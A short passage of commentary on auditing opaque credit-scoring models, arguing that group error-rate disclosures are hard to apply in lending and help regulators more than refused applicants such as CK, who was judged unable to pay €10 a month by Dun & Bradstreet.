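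The proposal is useful because a regulator could apply it to a model that nobody understands. But it would be harder to apply to lending than to many other decisions, because a bank can count the bad loans it made but not the rejected applicants who would have repaid. The bank could still report its approval rate for each group, though a difference between groups doesn't by itself show that the model is mistaken.

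Such disclosures also help a regulator more than the person who was refused. Even if CK had known Dun & Bradstreet's error rates for every group in Austria, she might still not have known why the company judged her unable to pay €10 a month.
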